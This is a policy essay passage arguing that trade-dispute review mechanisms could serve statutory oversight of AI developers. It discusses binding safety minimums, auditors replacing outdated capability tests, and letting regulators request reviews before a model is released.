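Some features of review that worked badly for states are more promising for AI, because a legislature can impose rules on a developer, while no legislature stands above the United States, Canada or Russia. A statute can set a minimum that a developer cannot amend, and a court can order the developer to obey it. The developer can lobby against the statute or decline to sell where it applies, but it cannot pass a law declaring the judgment unenforceable, as Russia did.

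Developers also have a weaker case than Congress for changing their own rules. When Congress amends a duty law, elected representatives vote in public and voters can remove them. A company's managers can revise a safety framework without asking the people who bear the risk, so a reviewer who blocks that revision does not overrule a democratic decision.

AI tests, however, go out of date much faster than trade law. Commerce still applies statutory wording from 1994, while most of Anthropic's tests of research ability are already too easy for its models. It may not make sense to fix a set of test questions for even one year, though it can for a tax rate over 15 years. It is better to fix the level of protection and let the auditor replace the questions, as clause 5 would allow if it also covered tests that had become too easy.

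Trade disputes also have an obvious complainant. A Canadian sawmill knows what it paid in duties and can require its government to request a panel. The people whom an unsafe model might harm usually do not know they are at risk, and they have no contract with the auditor. An AI statute would therefore need to give a regulator, or perhaps outside groups, the right to request a review. Customs can refund a deposit with interest, but a regulator cannot recall a dangerous answer once someone has used it, so the statute would also have to allow these requests before a model is released.
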